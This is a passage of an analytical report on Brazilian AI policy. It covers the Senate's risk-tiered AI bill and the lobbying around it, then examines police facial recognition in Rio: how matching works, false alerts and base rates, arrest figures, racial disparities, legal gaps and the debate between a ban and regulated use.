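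ITS Rio could fairly reply that strict liability for every use of AI would treat a spelling checker much like a medical device, that large companies can insure themselves more easily than start-ups, and that Idec's evidence concerns one well-studied industry. But ITS Rio's own method depends on evidence, and someone must be required to produce it. Every company whose software makes decisions about people could be required to keep records, notify those people and give an auditor access. These light duties would supply the evidence at a modest cost, and authorities could then grade the remaining duties by sector. This is compatible with ITS Rio's note, which includes a call for data transparency with protection for trade secrets, but ITS Rio doesn't make such records a condition of its plan.

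### What the Senate accepted

The Senate rejected ITS Rio's main request, to replace risk tiers with periodic reviews of each sector, and passed a bill that still classifies AI systems by level of risk. Congresso em Foco reported that Gomes directed governance duties at high-risk systems, changed rules that raised costs for industry, and added a simplified regime to encourage innovation and experimentation. These changes largely answer the institute's complaint about duties on lower-risk uses and partly meet its request for more support for innovation. It is less clear whether the Senate adopted the institute's wording on compulsory sandboxes or research.

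The note may have had little to do with these changes. Much stronger groups were pushing in the same direction, including the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta, which Brasil de Fato described as resisting the bill shortly before the committee vote. The November version also went beyond what ITS Rio had asked for. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*, Gomes removed worker protections at the CNI's request, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in preparing impact reports. ITS Rio had wanted more about employment in the bill, but it meant job creation and retraining.

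Some of what Idec wanted has reappeared in a separate consumer bill. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text in June 2026 with transparency duties, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. The bill might not help the supermarket applicant, since a job seeker is not obviously a consumer. The main AI bill matters more for her, and its duties could still become lighter. Prado reports that Ribeiro, who is writing the Chamber's version, favours more flexible obligations for the industry.

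## Facial recognition in Brazilian policing

Neither Bottino nor ITS Rio appears to have taken a public position on police use of facial recognition. Other Brazilians have debated it for years, and the national AI bill that the institute commented on would limit it.

### From a face to a police stop

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs on a list of wanted people. Software converts each face it finds into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face's features. It compares this template with those made from the photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a preset threshold, the system sends an alert.

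Rio's military police, the state force that patrols the streets, use a threshold of 77%, according to *Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a study by four of the force's officers. The figure is a point on a scale used by the software's Russian manufacturer, NTechLab, not a 77% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. NTechLab considers 77% very high. A lower threshold would catch more wanted people but also flag more innocent ones.

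After an alert, an analyst in a control room compares the camera image with the photograph on file. If they look alike, the analyst radios a name and description to the local battalion or nearby officers. The officers look for the person, check their documents against police records and make an arrest if they find an open warrant. The images are often hard to compare because the photograph on file may be badly lit and the person on camera may be moving, turned sideways or wearing a cap.

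### Why an accurate system can be mostly wrong

Suppose cameras scan a million faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. The system correctly flags 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 people. Only about one alert in twelve is therefore correct.

This is the base-rate problem. When very few of the people scanned are being sought, even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces more false alerts than true ones. A human check helps a lot. If the analyst rejected 95% of the false alerts and kept all the true ones, 90 true and 50 false alerts would remain, so more than a third of the alerts sent to officers would still be about the wrong person.

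### The spread of the cameras

Brazilian public bodies have used facial recognition since at least 2011, and their use of it rose markedly in 2018 and 2019, according to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024). The state of Bahia first tested it against fraud in free public transport and began using it to find fugitives in 2018. Rio's police adopted it for Carnival in 2019. Critics quoted in Privacy International's *Rio de Janeiro deploys ANPR and facial recognition for Carnival security* thought Carnival was a bad time to try it because people wear masks, glitter and heavy makeup. Later that year, the Justice Ministry made federal public security funds available for such systems.

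The main counts of facial recognition projects come from CESeC, a research centre on security and citizenship at Candido Mendes University in Rio. CESeC's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey with the Federal Public Defender's Office, found 337 active projects in public security and 81 million people potentially under surveillance. In September 2025 the centre's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, gave the Chamber of Deputies figures of 442 projects and 87 million people (Nunes, in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*). Some of the increase may come from better searching. A project may be a few cameras in a small town or a system for all of São Paulo, so the number of projects is a better guide to how many authorities have adopted the technology than to how many faces they scan.

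Brazilian police are still expanding their use of facial recognition. Cândido (2026) reports in *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas* that the technology has helped police in Minas Gerais arrest more than 2,500 people with open warrants since 2025. DOL's *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) reports that Rio's military police will have 77 facial recognition cameras at Copacabana's New Year celebrations. The public seems to approve. Rebello (2026) describes popular support for police use of AI in *Forças de segurança pública expandem uso de inteligência artificial no Brasil*, and Chatham House attributes Brazilians' openness to surveillance technology to widespread crime and high murder rates.

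### Who gets arrested

CESeC identified 184 arrests through facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90% of the people arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. CESeC found 509 cases from 2019 to 2022. Nunes says the true number is much higher than his team could track, so the cases they found are not a random sample. The percentage also depends on how well race was recorded in those cases.

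Black and mixed-race people make up a little over half of Brazil's population, so 90% is striking even with those limits. But it doesn't show that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. Most of the warrants may already be for Black people, or the police may put cameras where more Black people pass. In either case, even perfectly accurate software would reproduce the inequality. To measure the software's own bias, researchers would need the rate of false matches for each racial group.

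Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2018 test by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. That test measured how well commercial software guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from matching a face with a list. The Rio police data would be more useful because they include each person's gender and, apparently, race as attributed by others, but the officers' study doesn't break down the false matches by either.

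Mistakes in the list of wanted people can matter as much as mistakes in the matching. In 2019, police in Copacabana stopped a woman whom the cameras had matched with a fugitive and took her to a police post. After a long discussion, they discovered that she was the wrong woman. The real fugitive had already been in prison for years and should not have been on the list.

### What Rio's police figures can show

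The officers' study covers central Rio in 2024, where the system produced 1,312 alerts about wanted people.

| What happened after the alert | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers did not find the person | 753 | 57.4% |
| Officers arrested the person | 248 | 18.9% |
| Officers stopped the person but found no open warrant | 139 | 10.6% |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
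| The system failed or had no image | 58 | 4.4% |
| Officers found a warrant but election rules prevented arrest | 8 | 0.6% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops at capturing fugitives. In the same area and year, officers in a neighbourhood policing programme stopped 53,218 people and served 86 warrants, or one for every 618 stops. About one in two stops prompted by the cameras led to an arrest, which gives the ratio of 309. But the cameras sent officers after one named person with a supposed warrant, while the neighbourhood patrols stopped people on general suspicion. The ratio also compares arrests per stop, not the total number of fugitives caught.

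Total arrests are a better guide to the cameras' effect. Police in central Rio served 699 warrants in 2024, 16% more than the pre-pandemic average of 603 a year from 2016 to 2019. They made 451 of those arrests without the cameras, well below the earlier average, so they might have caught some of the other 248 people anyway. The officers write that one year of data is too little to measure the technology's effect.

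Of the 248 people arrested as "fugitives", 148 owed maintenance payments, a debt for which Brazilian courts can jail people. Another 42 faced warrants for robbery, and 13 for homicide or femicide. Children depend on maintenance, and a judge had ordered each arrest, but officers could probably have found many of the maintenance debtors at home or at work without scanning a crowd.

Of the 501 people whom officers stopped, 106 (21%) were the wrong person and another 28% had no open warrant, which the study attributes to inconsistent databases. Brasil de Fato reported a much lower false positive rate, 10%, from a 2024 hearing in Rio's state assembly. That figure covered a different area and period, but the gap could also be due to how false positives were counted, since the 106 people make up only 8% of all alerts.

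The study counts the 753 people whom officers never found as fugitives, though nobody checked their identity. If mistakes were as common among them as among the people stopped, about 160 were not the people sought. Officers may never have looked for some of the 753, because, according to the study, its data don't separate failed searches from alerts that officers never followed up. Readers also can't calculate the software's own false-alert rate, because the study doesn't give the number of faces scanned or the number of alerts that analysts rejected.

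The officers argue that releasing a wrongly identified person at once cancels any violation of rights. Under a human rights approach, the stop itself still counts as a violation, and someone must explain it and prevent another. In Aracaju, in the north-east, police stopped a Black woman three times during a festival in 2024 after facial recognition flagged her, according to *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025) by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations. Releasing her after the first stop did not correct whatever had caused the alert.

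### The law on police biometrics

Brazil's data protection law treats a face template as sensitive data, but it largely exempts data the state processes solely for public security. It leaves such data to a separate law, which must keep police measures proportionate and strictly necessary. Nunes was still asking Congress for specific legislation in September 2025. Without it, according to a campaign booklet from Fundação Heinrich Böll (2023), the public can't easily find out how the police store and share face data.

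In August 2026, the data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the use of facial recognition to take attendance in Paraná's schools. It found that the law behind the scheme had no adequate rule for sensitive data, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Agência suspende uso de reconhecimento facial para chamadas escolares no Paraná* (2026). CESeC's survey found no comparable supervision of the police. Because of the exemption, there may be no regulator who can stop police from using facial recognition.

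Justice Ministry ordinance 961/2025 partly fills the gap with guidelines for using AI and other technology in criminal investigation and security intelligence. But an ordinance ranks below a law, and a later minister can revoke it. According to an earlier investigation by the news agency Pública, published by Brasil de Fato, Rio's civil and military police used separate software with very flexible protocols, and no outside body checked them systematically.

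The AI bill that the Senate passed would ban live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. In Nunes's version of the article, police could use it when strictly necessary to prevent a concrete threat or to find a victim or a particular person suspected of a serious crime. They could also use it to look for missing people. Nunes objects that the text doesn't define "serious crime" or "strictly necessary" and doesn't require a specific law before police rely on the exceptions.

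Under that wording, police could search for a murder suspect but probably not for someone behind on maintenance payments. However, Nunes seems to have condensed the article, and drafts in the Senate also had an exception for serving arrest warrants. That exception would cover nearly everything Rio's police now do with the cameras, so it matters more than the ban.

A separate bill, PL 1828/23, would allow facial recognition in streets, stations, train carriages and public buildings, according to Câmara dos Deputados, which listed it for a possible plenary vote in July 2026. The bill requires transparency and data security and forbids "mass surveillance". But a live system has to scan everyone who passes to find one person, so the ban means little unless the law defines the term.

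### A ban or regulated use

The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights") calls for a total ban, according to Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. Nunes also favours a general ban. He argues that errors fall more heavily on Black people and residents of poor districts, and that police could use the cameras to identify and intimidate protesters. Better software might reduce the errors, but it would also make protesters easier to identify.

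Nunes also questions the benefits. He cites a study of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera system, which costs R$10 million a month. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in places with and without a policy, and found no significant change in crime indicators. This is better evidence on crime than a count of arrests, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. A system can also find fugitives without reducing crime. Nunes adds that some towns in Bahia received the technology while fewer than 5% of homes had sanitation. This argument is weaker, because a ban would not necessarily shift the money to sanitation.

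Supporters of regulated use point to the people the cameras find. José Guerrero, a speaker at a workshop recorded in NIC.br's *Uso do Reconhecimento Facial em Políticas Públicas*, considered the technology very effective for locating fugitives and missing people. But he wanted the authorities to use it differently, because once a child is registered at 12 or 13, software can recognise them for at least 40 years. Simone Ferreira (2025), in a University of Brasília dissertation, argues that the lack of clear rules also hampers the police, because it leaves them without firm legal backing. She proposes a national framework that combines flexible rules with transparency and institutional accountability.

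The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could enforce such a framework. Ramiro and Cruz (2023), in *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance*, found that cities commonly leave the supply of these systems to private companies, often without transparency. This supports the campaigners' doubts. A legislator who prefers regulation could address them by allowing police to use the systems only if they publish the number of faces scanned, alerts rejected, people stopped and errors by race. Restricting the list to serious crimes would also reduce false matches, since the software would compare each passer-by with fewer photographs.

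Nunes himself asks for much of this if Congress refuses a ban, including independent audits, impact assessments and published performance figures. He would allow exceptions only after Congress passed a specific law with those safeguards. The police already use the cameras, so they would have to switch them off until then, which is the part of his proposal they are least likely to accept.
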